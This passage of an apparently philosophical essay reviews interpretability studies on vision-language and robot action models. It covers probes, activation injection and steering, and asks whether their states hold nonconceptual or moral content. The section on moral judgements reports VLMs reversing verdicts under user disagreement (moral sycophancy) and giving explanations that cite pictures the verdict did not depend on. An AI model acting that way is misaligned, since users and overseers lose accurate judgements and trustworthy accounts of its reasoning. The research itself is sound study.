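In three of the tasks, a dot marks a point in one picture and four lettered dots mark points in another. Depending on the task, the matching point is the same part of a different animal or car (semantic correspondence), a part with the same function, such as a handle (object affordance), or the same spot in different light or from a different angle (low-level matching). To test the encoder alone, the researchers compared its vector for the patch under the first dot with its vectors for the patches under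 the other four, and took the most similar one as the encoder's answer. They asked the VLM the same question in words. The other tasks ask which of two objects is nearer, which of two paintings matches the style of a third, and which picture in a set shows a different object from the rest.

These are the results for the image-only encoder DINOv2:

| Task | Encoder alone | VLM | VLM with a blank picture | Guessing |
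|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 25% |
| Semantic correspondence | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 25% |
| Object affordance | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% | 25% |
| Depth | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 50% |
| Art style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% | 50% |
| Odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% | 25–33% |

On most of these tasks, the VLM did about as well without the picture as with it. It also favoured certain letters whether or not it had a picture, which may be why some scores are below chance. The other three encoders also did better alone than inside a VLM. The same was true, in nearly every case, of the encoders from three widely used VLMs whose developers had trained all the parts to work together.

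Fu and colleagues tested three explanations. One was that visual information gets lost on its way through the model. They repeated the encoder test on the vectors for the same patches after the projector and after each layer of the language model, and accuracy mostly held up. The main exception was the last layer, where DINOv2's accuracy on affordance and art style fell sharply.

Another possible explanation was that the questions were badly worded. To test this, the researchers put up to ten trainable vectors in front of the question and adjusted them on 1,000 examples, which is like searching for the best prompt without being limited to real words. Accuracy rose only slightly.

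The remaining possible cause was the language model's ability to use what it receives. The researchers trained the encoder, the projector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of weights each time. On most tasks, training the language model helped most. It also weakened the preference for certain letters and made one early layer draw more on the patches containing the dots.

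This is good evidence that the language model is the bottleneck, but the comparison favours the encoders. The researchers chose which patches to compare and how to compare them, while the VLM had to find the letters in the picture, interpret the question and work out a method. For depth, they also trained an extra network to turn the encoder's vectors into distances, and that network may account for part of the 88.7%. The results show that the information could be extracted from the encoders' output, but not that the VLM had worked out the right answer and then given a different one.

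### Correct counts behind wrong answers

Counting comes closer to that situation. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, gave four small VLMs artificial pictures of one to nine objects. They recorded the activations at the last position of the prompt, just before the model answered. They trained one set of probes on these activations to predict the true number, another to predict the number the model would give, and a third to predict whether the model would be wrong.

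Averaged over the models, most kinds of probe recovered the true number with an F1 score above 80%. The models' own accuracy ranged from 24% to 92%, depending on the model and the type of picture. Probes could also read the true number at earlier layers than the model's answer. The researchers measured the overlap between the directions used by probes for the true number and those used by probes for the model's answer, on a scale from 0 (all at right angles) to 1 (identical). The overlap was limited for linear probes and close to zero for nonlinear ones, which suggests that the true number and the model's answer occupy largely separate parts of the activations.

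The researchers then steered one of the models, InternVL2-1B. If w_c is the probe's direction for the number c, y is the true number and ŷ is the model's answer, they moved the activation along

d = (w_y − w_ŷ) / ‖w_y − w_ŷ‖

On pictures with varied colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27% to about 46%. Random directions had little effect at low strengths and reduced accuracy at higher ones, so the model uses this direction. But the formula contains the true number, so the researchers were pushing the model towards an answer they already knew. The improvement doesn't show that the model could have reached that answer without their help.

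A second experiment avoids this problem. Whenever a probe predicted a mistake, the researchers told the model its answer was definitely wrong and asked again. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points on average and by 15.6 in the best case. In that case, however, telling the model it was wrong about every picture worked slightly better (50.9% accuracy against 50.2%).

The probes also may not have been detecting an exact count. The objects in the artificial pictures had a fixed size, so the coloured area grew with their number, and a probe could partly rely on area. The error-detection method also worked on real photographs, which makes area less likely to be the full explanation. This matters because a rough sense of amount, like the one Beck attributes to animals, is a candidate for nonconceptual content, while an exact count is not. The probes' mistakes could help distinguish the two, since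 a rough sense of amount should lead to confusing eight with nine much more often than one with two.

Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, trace the errors of seven VLMs to an even later step, where the last layer's activations are converted into words. Retraining the output layer alone improved accuracy by up to 21%.

Expectations also affect what a model reports. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested models on pictures and edited versions of them, such as an ostrich with a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of 197 ordinary pictures but in only 6 of the edited ones, where it usually gave the number that had been right before the edit. In about half of the cases where it gave this familiar number, a probe at some middle layer had assigned the true number a probability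 above 50%. In a larger model from the same family, the figure was 62.5%. Later layers increasingly favoured the familiar number.

Zhou and colleagues also tried activation injection, copying the activation at the last prompt position from the run with the edited picture into the run with the ordinary one. In the early and middle layers, this barely moved the model towards the edited picture's number. The effect more than tripled at layer 27 of 36, during a step that gathers information from other positions. So although a probe could decode the true number from the last prompt position in the middle layers, the model hardly used it there. The model may have used other copies of the number at the positions that hold the picture, which this experiment did not change.

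The model reports that the three-legged ostrich has two legs, although some of its activations still indicate three. This reverses the Müller-Lyer illusion, since the report is mistaken rather than the perception. The activations persist despite the model's expectations, as Raftopoulos and Müller require of nonconceptual content, but they represent a number of legs, which looks like conceptual content. This is another reason to doubt that insulation from beliefs makes a state nonconceptual.

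### Failing to see, or failing to know

Models give wrong answers about pictures for several reasons, not all of which involve information that the model has but doesn't use. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied attention, the mechanism by which a layer draws on information at other positions. They used pictures in which people had marked the region containing the evidence for the right answer. The deeper layers attended much more to the marked regions than to the rest of the picture, even when the model answered incorrectly.

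The paper's title overstates this result. Attention shows where a model takes information from but not what information it takes, so a model could attend to a price tag and still misread the price. The researchers also highlighted the regions the model had attended to and showed it the picture again, which improved accuracy in several families of models. They take this as a sign that the models had perceived the evidence but underused it. It could equally mean that the models hadn't fully perceived it the first time.

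In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) separated the causes of wrong answers by asking extra questions. A model might wrongly answer that the moth in a photograph is native to North America. To check whether it recognised the moth, they asked whether this was a pale tussock moth, then tried three wrong names. If the model passed, they repeated the original question with the moth's name in it. A model that now answered correctly had recognised the moth and could state the fact, but hadn't connected the two.

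Across four VLMs and two sets of questions, this explained 13% to 21% of all cases. In 37% to 64% of cases, the model recognised the subject but answered wrongly even when given the name, so it probably didn't know the fact. In another 6% to 26%, it didn't recognise the subject. Probes on the activations were barely better than chance at distinguishing facts the model could state once given the name from facts it couldn't state at all.

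### Which gaps suggest nonconceptual content

Some of this unreported information is plainly conceptual. Words can express where a moth comes from. There are also words for the numbers one to nine, which apply to any kind of object and can be used in arithmetic. If a model's activations contain the right number but its answer is wrong, the most likely explanation is a bad connection between the activations and the answer. Things that the model has no word for are better candidates for nonconceptual content.

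In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the semantic correspondence test but separated points that have a name, such as a bicycle's pedal, from points that don't, such as the joint between two particular tubes of its frame. They compared each VLM's answers with matches made directly from the marked points' activations inside the language model. When Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned step by step, its answers were almost as accurate as the activation matches on named points (65.3% against 68.6%), but much less accurate on unnamed ones (47.9% against 61.6%).

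The contrast was greater for simple drawings. The same model could match familiar shapes such as stars and circles almost perfectly, but on random curved outlines it scored 57.1%, while a comparison of its activations scored 86.1%. When it reasoned in words first, its score fell to 37.7%, apparently because it made up descriptions that misled it. Faces fit the pattern less well, since this model's gap was 7.6 points for celebrities it could name and 8.4 points for strangers.

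The researchers also used the "logit lens", which shows the word that an activation would produce if the model stopped at that layer. When Gemma 3 processed a star, the words were irrelevant at first, then "triangle" and "pointed", and finally "star". Squiggles produced fewer distinct words, so if the model relied on vocabulary, it had less to tell them apart by. Much as with the paint chips, the activations distinguish two outlines that the model may describe in the same way.

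If a model does poorly because it lacks words for what it sees, teaching it some should help. Shahgir and colleagues taught Qwen3-VL-2B arbitrary names for squiggles, without ever training it to compare two pictures. Its score on matching squiggles rose from 29% to 86% when the names were ordinary nouns such as "cup", and to 63% when they were random strings. This is similar to teaching the household robot the word "blick" for a distance, and it fits Roskies's point about how people learn the concept of red. But the training changed the model's weights, so it may also have improved the model's perception of the shapes.

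Names helped but weren't necessary. When the researchers instead trained the model to match squiggles directly, using 1,000 pairs of pictures, it scored 98.7% on new squiggles and over 90% on simple mazes, which it had never seen. Its activations were less word-like than after training with ordinary nouns. The model could therefore give correct answers about shapes it had no names for, as one would expect if Heck is right that nonconceptual content can still be reported. But it only had to report which shape matched, which is much less than describing the shape.

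The squiggles are an imperfect example of nonconceptual *content* because, by the working standard, a state has content only if the model uses it. Before any extra training, Qwen3-VL-2B matched squiggles hardly better than chance, so there was little sign that it used the differences between them. A VLM outputs only text, so such use could not show up in any other output. The larger model is a better example because its score of 57.1% suggests that it used some, but not all, of the shape information.

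Fine depth is another plausible candidate, since Peacocke's point about seen distances applies to it. A depth map also has the structure that the content view needs, because it gives every point a particular distance. However, Fu and colleagues got their depth map from the network they had added, and they only asked which of two objects was closer. It would be more informative to ask a VLM for the distance itself and compare the precision of its answers with that of a probe.

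There is also evidence that language models can add to what an encoder provides. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) describes experiments on three VLMs with CLIP encoders. When the researchers blocked some of the attention through which visual features pick up context, the language model could largely make up for the loss. This may be compatible with the finding that the language model is the bottleneck, because the information in these experiments was semantic, and the results for named and unnamed points suggest that language models should help most with that kind of information. A language model may be able to compensate for a blurry image of a dog and still fail to use clear visual information about a squiggle.

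The gaps also shrink as models grow. Between the 2B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL, the gap for squiggles fell from 45.2 to 29.0 points, and the gap for named points fell from 11.3 to 3.3. The studies of shapes, counts and recognition that give model sizes used only VLMs with 14 billion parameters or fewer. These tests require access to activations, so nobody outside the companies that make the strongest current models can run them on those models.

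### Moral judgements about pictures

We might expect a similar gap for moral content, since Condez and colleagues' classifier suggests that encoders already contain a good deal of it. Several 2026 studies test how VLMs judge moral situations that involve pictures.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-SCALE*, paired 8,444 computer-generated pictures with 21,977 descriptions of actions someone might take in the situation shown. Three people rated the moral acceptability of each action from 1 to 5 and said whether they had relied on the text, the picture or both. In one example, someone accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. This sounds risky from the text alone, but the picture shows an overheated person and a concerned older adult in a public place in daylight, and people rated the action as neutral. The picture mattered to people's judgement for 82% of the actions.

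Six VLMs, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then rated the actions. All of them scored about 0.94 out of 1 on a standard measure of ranking quality. But when two actions went with the same picture and their average human ratings differed by at least one point, the models ordered them correctly only 53% to 62% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and individual human raters agreed with the other two raters 72% of the time. The models did worst when one judgement depended on the picture alone and the other on the picture and text together.

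Park and colleagues also examined the models' explanations. An automated verifier judged whether each explanation needed the picture to justify the verdict or merely mentioned it. For actions where people had relied on the picture, 54% to 79% of the explanations rested on the text alone or on no clear evidence. These percentages are approximate because the verifier agreed with human judges on only 71.5% of a sample. The researchers therefore also replaced pictures with a grey patch, and the rating often stayed the same even when the explanation had seemed to depend on the picture.

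In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked whether models decide differently when a dilemma comes as a picture. They generated 84,240 dilemmas in the style of a video game, varying factors such as the number of lives at stake and whether the decision-maker would benefit. They gave the dilemmas to six models as short texts, as pictures with the text printed inside them, and as captions the models had first written for those pictures.

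Most models given text were more willing to sacrifice some people when doing so would save more. LLaMA-3.2-90B's probability of acting rose from 0.1, when ten people would die to save one, to 0.6, when one would die to save ten. With pictures, it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the numbers were. LLaVA-v1.6-34B rarely acted when given text but almost always acted when given pictures. Pictures also made several models more willing to act when they would benefit themselves. Captions affected how models weighed the numbers much less than pictures did, so the extra detail in the scenes can't explain the pictures' effect on that weighing. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more consistent than most.

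These results may depend more on how the models read text than on how they see the scene, because the facts of the dilemma appeared as text inside the picture. Yang and colleagues confirmed that the models could transcribe this text almost perfectly, but a number that a model can transcribe when asked may still have little effect on its decision. Showing the models a picture of the text without any scene would help settle this.

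The changes also may not all have been for the worse. The models preferred to save humans over animals, the young over the old and women over men when given text, but most of these preferences shrank towards zero when they were given pictures. Yang and colleagues treat this as a loss of moral discrimination, which is reasonable for the preference for humans over animals but less obviously so for the preference for women over men.

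### How easily the verdicts change

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, tried to reverse the moral verdicts of 23 VLMs without changing what was right or wrong about the case, and succeeded 40.3% of the time on average. An invented cultural, historical or legal justification reversed about 42% of verdicts when it was part of the question, but only about 25% when printed on the picture. This supports the suspicion that models give less weight to text inside pictures. A tick or cross on the picture reversed about 12%.

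The most effective method, at about 63%, was to make the model's reply begin with the opposite verdict. This is weak evidence about moral judgement, because the model may simply be continuing coherently from an opening it didn't choose. Disagreement alone reversed about 59% of verdicts, which is more worrying. The researchers told the models up to five times that they were wrong, for instance by claiming that the behaviour was common practice. Giving in to this pressure is a moral form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

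Larger models were not reliably better at resisting disagreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of verdicts reversed by disagreement rose from about 72% to 88% in the Qwen2.5-VL family but fell from 51% to 14% in the InternVL3 family. This difference suggests that training matters more than size.

### What the answers can't show about moral perception

All three moral studies base their conclusions on the models' answers, not their activations. Yang and colleagues call their analysis mechanistic, by which they mean that they controlled the inputs precisely. They conclude that pictures activate "intuition-like pathways", and Liu and colleagues suggest that the reversals come from a poor internal understanding of moral concepts. These may be good guesses, but the answers alone don't support them over other explanations.

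Researchers can test whether a model's verdict depends on a picture by removing the picture and seeing whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't change, the model's answers alone can't show why. Its activations may contain no information about the harm in the picture, or they may contain information that doesn't affect the verdict, as with the ostrich's third leg. Similarly, when a model gives in to a user who disagrees, its activations may still distinguish the harmful action from a harmless one, or they may have stopped doing so during the conversation.

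Researchers could adapt the counting experiments to test this by recording activations while a model rates the actions in MM-SCALE, then training one probe on the human ratings and another on the model's own. They would need to use actions that people judged differently because of the picture, since otherwise a probe could predict the ratings from the text alone. If the first probe recovered the human ratings when the model's verdict ignored the picture, the model's activations would contain moral information that its answer left out. Running both probes before and after a user's objections would show whether that information remains when the verdict changes.

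Even then, the information might be conceptual, since these models all have words such as "unacceptable" and "cruel". A stronger case for nonconceptual content would need something like a moral squiggle. Researchers could look for pairs of scenes that people consistently judge to differ slightly in how threatening or degrading they are. The model's activations would also have to distinguish the two scenes, while the model rated and described them identically even when asked to compare them.

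## What do robot models represent when they act?

A VLM produces only text, so when its activations contain a difference that its answers don't reflect, it is hard to tell whether the model uses that difference. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also moves a robot, so its states can affect the robot's movements without being expressed in words. Evans's account of how people perceive space suggests that such effects are part of what the states represent.

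### Perceiving a place by being able to reach it

Evans's example was a sound heard from the left. Terms such as "left", "up" and "in front" locate a sound relative to the listener's body. Grush's *Skill and Spatial Content* quotes Evans's explanation that such terms "derive their meaning from their (complicated) connections with the actions of the subject". The listener doesn't have to move, and may even be paralysed, but the sound has to put the listener in a position to turn towards it or point at it.

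Grush compares reading one's pulse on a heart monitor with feeling it with a finger on the neck. The monitor gives the rate more precisely, but someone who feels the pulse can immediately nod in time with it, which they couldn't do from reading "72" on a screen. In his view, this readiness to use a skill is part of what the experience represents.

Philosophers disagree about how far to take the idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception*, Evans did not reduce perception to dispositions to behave. The encyclopedia also reports that Adrian Cussins explained the nonconceptual content of experience in terms of abilities. *Subjectivity, Objectivity and Frames of Reference in Evans's Theory of Thought* contrasts the content of experience with that of judgements, which can be true or false. Toribio (2015), in *Opacity, Know-How States, and their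 Content*, argues that knowing how to do something also has nonconceptual content that can be accurate or inaccurate. Grush leaves open whether content that depends on skill must be nonconceptual.

Three predictions follow for a robot model. A state that guides the gripper to a mug should locate the mug by how the arm would reach it. A camera on the wrist and a camera above the table should feed the same states, since Evans held that "there is only one egocentric space, because there is only one behavioural space" (quoted in *The structure of egocentric space*). And the state should track the mug, so that the arm reaches for the new location when somebody moves it.

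### Replaying one task during another

Grant and colleagues' experiments address a question close to the last prediction. A robot model that has learned to put a can of soup in a basket does so reliably, but drops the soup on the floor if someone moves the basket five centimetres to the left. The model might be acting on a representation of the task, or repeating a movement towards where the basket used to be.

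The researchers studied five models with 450 million to 7 billion parameters (π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5) and ACT, a small model that doesn't use language. They ran more than 420,000 rollouts (single attempts at a task), nearly all in simulation.

The researchers mainly used activation injection, in which they recorded a model's activations during a successful attempt at one task, A, and injected them at every step of a different task, B, in B's own scene. In π0.5, they overwrote the activations in the last two of the 18 layers of the action expert, the network that generates movements. The arm might apply a general idea such as "pick up the cup" to the scene in front of the camera if the recorded activations encoded one, but it would follow A's path if they encoded a path.

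To tell these apart, the researchers compared each movement a with the movements from ordinary attempts at A and B:

Δ = cos(a, a_A) − cos(a, a_B)

The cosine is 1 when two movements have the same direction, so a positive Δ means the arm is moving more as it would in task A. The headline figures leave out near-ties, where Δ is within 0.05 of zero.

| Model | Followed task A, near-ties excluded | Followed task A, near-ties included | Succeeded at task B |
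|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% (by gripper velocity) | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The result for π0.5 held across 1,968 attempts, and it held again when the researchers cut the model's final training data by 90%. When they injected a random direction of the same size, the arm moved more like it does in task A in 45.5% of 200 attempts, which is about chance. So the effect depends on what the recorded activations contain.

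For the other models, the evidence is much less clear. GR00T's figure drops from 57.0% to 6.7% under a different measure, and X-VLA's depends heavily on how one treats near-ties. ACT didn't respond to the injection, so it provides no evidence either way. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to its design, in which layers that use the VLM's states alternate with layers that don't. But their intervention on SmolVLA was also weaker, which could explain much of the difference. In the other models they replaced a layer's whole output, while in SmolVLA they could replace only what one component of each layer adds, leaving the rest of the activation intact.

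"Replaying" also slightly overstates the result. When the researchers compared the shapes of whole paths, π0.5 came closer to task A in 87% of 338 attempts, but in only 46% of the 24 attempts at long tasks. When they injected A's activations in shuffled order, 87% of attempts still counted as following A on their step-by-step measure. Shuffled activations can't reproduce the original path, so attempts must score partly for moving in roughly the right direction.

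### Blocks that had moved

Grant and colleagues then repeated the experiment on a real arm, a UR10e. They trained π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, and it succeeded in 76% of attempts. When they told it to put a plush toy in a bowl but injected activations from a block-stacking task, it performed the block task in 26 of 26 attempts. When they reversed the two tasks, it performed the toy task in 18 of 26. In all eight failures, the arm began by reaching for the toy, which is soft and hard to grip. Without injection, the arm never performed the wrong task in 49 attempts, and when they injected a random direction, it did so once in 48.

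Next, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 attempts, the gripper went to the old position, closed, and then opened at the recorded release point. It closed on nothing if the old position was empty, and picked up another block if one was there. When the researchers swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly but with the colours in the wrong order.

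This looks like a clear failure of the recombination test, which checks whether a state has separable parts. The injected state sent the arm to a particular place regardless of what was there. If it had one part for the block and another for its position, the model could have kept the first and taken the position from the camera. The state is neither a concept of the block nor a concept of stacking that applies wherever the blocks are. It isn't quite a skill in Evans's sense either, because a skill would adjust to where the block is.

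### What the injection cut off

The method used on the physical arm considerably weakens this reading. π0.5 generates a movement by refining random numbers in several steps. On the physical arm, the researchers reused both the activations and the random numbers from the recording. They had found in simulation that reusing both reproduced the recorded movement exactly.

This is the expected result of overwriting the last layers of a movement generator. The camera can affect a movement only through those layers. Because the injection replaced them, the arm couldn't have followed the displaced block, regardless of what π0.5 represents about blocks.

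The arm did reach for the displaced object when the researchers gave it the ordinary instruction and injected nothing. So the unmodified model met the prediction that its reach should keep up with the object, at least over 10 to 15 centimetres. The injection experiments do show that π0.5's late layers carry information about a specific movement to a specific place, and that this information is enough to determine what the arm does.

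The better evidence that these models depend on fixed positions comes from tests that don't alter their activations. In LIBERO-PRO, a simulated test that moves objects away from their positions in training, π0.5's success rate falls from 92–98% to 8–38%. On one long task, Grant and colleagues found a run of 25 starting layouts on which it always failed, although it succeeded on 23 of the 25 layouts on one side of that run and 20 of the 25 on the other. These failures bear on whether the model's states have content. If an unaltered model sends the gripper to where the basket was in training, it is natural to say that one of its states misrepresents the basket's position. Errors caused by injecting a state don't show this, because the experimenter introduced them.

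A state that specifies positions on a table may be the kind of nonconceptual content Evans had in mind. Grant and colleagues describe the movements as bound to "absolute workspace coordinates", but the arm's base does not move, so every fixed position on the table is also fixed relative to the robot's body. They acknowledge that the coordinates could instead be relative to the scene, which they could have tested by shifting the whole simulated world. Testing whether the coordinates are egocentric would require moving the robot's base while leaving the table in place.

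### Where the goal comes from

If the late layers carry a movement, something earlier has to select it. To find out what, Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, in scenes that allowed several tasks. π0.5 completed the intended task in 12 of 150 attempts, compared with 139 with the real instruction. When the researchers added a single direction to the activations at the filler's positions, in an early layer of the VLM, the model completed the task in 113 of 150 attempts. Adding a random direction gave 6 successes, and adding the direction for a different task gave 2. Similar edits worked on SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, but not on OpenVLA-OFT, which doesn't separate the two parts.

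In SmolVLA, overwriting the action expert makes the arm reach for the wrong place, while overwriting the VLM tends to make the arm stall.

VLAs may have concepts upstream and nonconceptual control downstream. This would reverse the order in Evans's picture, where nonconceptual information comes first and concepts apply to it, but the reverse order is coherent. People also decide in words to pick up a cup and then do it without putting the details of the movement into words.

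The downstream half of this hypothesis fits the evidence well. The late states of π0.5 specify a particular movement, so they have no obvious way to represent that the block is not on the left, or that it is either on the left or on the right. They match Heck's description of content that is structured like a map rather than a belief.

The upstream half is much less secure. The direction that restored the goal came from attempts at the same task in the same scene, so it only reselected something the model could already do. A jukebox button likewise selects a song without containing a concept of the song. Concepts should also combine with negation, but when π0.5 was told *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts. This may be a gap in training, since demonstrations of a robot obeying "do not" are presumably rare. In LIBERO-PRO, success fell to about zero when the instructions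 were for tasks outside the training set.

Robot models show some signs of recombination. Grant and colleagues describe a study in which blending the VLM's states for two instructions made π0, a predecessor of π0.5, chain the two behaviours into a new task. The same study found that π0 maps object names to the places where those objects had appeared in demonstrations, which falls far short of having a concept of the object. Physical Intelligence reports emergent abilities in its newer model π0.7, but Grant and colleagues note that nobody has explored whether these come from recombination or from a larger stock of memorised movements.

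Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined which words in an instruction matter. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and changed one aspect of the instruction at a time, for both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They estimated how much restoring the original activations in each layer of the action generator would change the error in the predicted movement.

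In both models, reversing a direction, such as changing "the left plate" to "the right plate", produced the largest estimated effects in the early layers. Replacing an object's name with the name of something not in the scene made little difference. In GR00T, it had almost the same effect as replacing the name with a synonym. If the model used the noun to think about the object, changing "mug" to "umbrella" should matter more than changing "mug" to "cup". We would expect direction words to be important if, as Evans thought, their meaning is closely connected to action.

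The evidence for these results is much stronger for GR00T than for π0.5. Wulff and Cangelosi mostly used a gradient-based approximation that takes less compute than injecting activations. When they checked it against actual activation injection, the correlation was 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5, where the approximation also got the sign wrong for direction words. They also point out that they compared every prediction with the original demonstration, which shows that a word influences the movement but not that it does so in the right way.

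### Fast, slow and careful

Some directions inside robot models seem to have a meaning that applies across tasks. Part of each layer's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) examined which words each vector would make more likely if it went straight to the output. They found that many of these vectors still favour recognisable groups of words after robot training, even though the trained model outputs only actions.

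They then selected 10 or 20 vectors associated with "fast" and the same number associated with "slow", and amplified one group or the other while OpenVLA performed ten simulated tasks. The gripper moved about 28% further on average with the "fast" vectors than with the "slow" ones. Vectors associated with "up" affected the gripper's position roughly twelve times as much in the late layers as in the early ones.

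Häon and colleagues found vectors in every layer that favour robot-action tokens alongside ordinary words. This complicates the division between concepts upstream and control downstream, at least in a model like OpenVLA that has no separate action expert. The "slow" vectors also affect the handling of different objects in different scenes, so they are more general than a movement bound to one place. That makes them a better candidate for a concept, although a volume knob is general in the same way and is not a concept.

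Speed and height are relevant to value because fast, low movements break more things. But a slow movement isn't necessarily careful, because a slow arm can still crush a hand. Häon and colleagues mention "careful" as an idea that a group of vectors might correspond to, but they experimented only with speed and height.

### Success and failure

States that distinguish success from failure look more promising. Grant and colleagues predicted from GR00T's activations, with 96.4% accuracy, whether an attempt would succeed. But success depends heavily on the task and the layout, so a probe that recognised a difficult layout could predict failure even if nothing in the model represented how the attempt was going.

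Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, went further and used such information to improve a robot's performance. For each of 15 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, they collected up to ten successes and ten failures by π0.5. They trained linear classifiers on the action expert's activations to tell the two apart, and used each classifier's weights w as a steering direction:

h + sα(‖h‖ / ‖w‖)w

Here h is the activation, α is the strength, and s is +1 or −1. The average success rate rose from 44.4% to 66.2%, while a random direction left it at 44.0%. On a physical robot, the method raised π0.5's average success at removing a memory module from a motherboard and unplugging a USB connector from 18% to 38%.

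The signs of s that the researchers used are evidence against the view that they turned up a state in π0.5 for "this is going well". The classifiers' weights point towards failure, so on that view s = −1 should help. But on six of the 15 simulated tasks, and on both physical ones, the researchers used s = +1, which pushes the activations towards what the classifier had learned to label as failure. Success still rose on five of those six tasks, in one case from 39.3% to 90.0%. (They tried the opposite sign only when the first one made performance steadily worse, so s = −1 might have helped on some of these tasks too.) Lei and colleagues suggest that each direction represents some factor that the robot can have too much or too little of for a given task.

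That factor seems to vary with the mistake. On one task, the robot kept picking up butter instead of alphabet soup. The direction for that task worsened performance on a very similar one, where the robot confused the soup with salad dressing. But a direction transferred well between two tasks on which the robot's usual mistake was a poor grip on a bowl. The labels also contributed to this specificity, because the researchers marked a failed attempt as failing from the moment the gripper left the region that successful attempts had passed through. A classifier could therefore do well by detecting a gripper in the wrong place.

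These directions causally affect behaviour, but there is little reason to think that they represent anything as good or bad. If they represented failure as such, pushing the activations towards failure shouldn't have helped the robot succeed.

### Learned value functions

A better candidate is a learned value function, which estimates how well things will turn out from a given situation. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the value of a situation s is

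V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. AlphaZero's estimate of its chances in a chess position is a number of this kind.

Lei and colleagues describe several systems that add something similar to a robot model. V-GPS reranks the model's candidate movements using a value function. Guided Action Flow uses a critic, trained on successful and failed attempts, to adjust a movement while the model is generating it. Lei and colleagues also built a simple reranking system, in which a classifier picked the most promising of 16 candidates. It raised π0.5's success rate to 58.6%, but took about eight times as long to choose each movement.

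Value functions like these evaluate movements the robot hasn't made, so, like AlphaZero's estimate, they may well represent situations as good or bad without evaluative concepts. But in these systems the evaluator is added to the robot model, so its existence doesn't show that π0.5 itself evaluates anything.

The number estimates success at a task, which is a value only in the sense that it is what the engineer wanted. If the reward depends only on whether the mug reaches the shelf, a path that knocks over a glass gets the same estimate as one that doesn't, unless breaking the glass makes the robot less likely to finish. A robot could estimate this sort of value very well and still be indifferent to everything else in the kitchen.

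### Looking for harm

Interpretability work on VLAs has mostly concerned movement and performance. Grant and colleagues compare their study with six earlier ones that changed VLA activations. Those six targeted things like speed, object choice and task success, and none targeted hazards, fragility or harm to people. The 79 concepts that Grant and colleagues identified with their sparse autoencoders also concern motion, objects and space.

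Fragility would be a good place to start, because the VLM inside a robot model presumably has the concept already. It could probably answer correctly if asked whether an egg or a golf ball breaks more easily. But this information could easily fail to reach the action expert, the part of the model that controls the gripper. Researchers could train one probe on the VLM's activations and another on the action expert's, using pairs of objects that match in size and shape but differ in how easily they break. If both probes worked, researchers could add the "fragile" direction while the robot picked up a golf ball and measure how hard it squeezed.

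To test whether a model represents harm to people, one could have a simulated robot carry a kettle past a hand on some trials and past an oven glove of the same shape on others. A test of physical safety would record only whether the arm kept its distance, which isn't enough to show that the model represents the danger. People who demonstrate a task for a robot tend to steer around hands, so a model that copied their paths would pass. The hand would therefore have to be somewhere that no demonstrator had needed to avoid.

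## Which of its internal states can a model put into words?

Researchers can't ask π0.5's action expert what it represents, because it outputs only movements. They can ask a language model, and then change its activations to find out where the answer came from. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They traced the models' reports to a small part of the activations, and found that much skilled processing doesn't use that part.

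### The Jacobian lens

One way to find out which words an activation makes more likely is to change it slightly and see which words rise in probability. In a single text, the result depends on what the model is doing. For example, a state representing France might make "Paris" more likely in a sentence about capitals and "euro" more likely in one about money. Averaging over many texts mostly cancels out these differences and leaves the words that the state generally makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text.

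Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 passages of ordinary text. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at position t in that layer, and h_final,t′ is the activation in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final activation changes when each number in the earlier one changes slightly. E is the average over passages and positions. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this table and then turn the result into words as the model itself does after its last layer:

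lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The norm step rescales the vector, W_U gives every item in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The output is a ranked list of words and word fragments. Leaving out J_ℓ gives the older logit lens, which works poorly in early layers.

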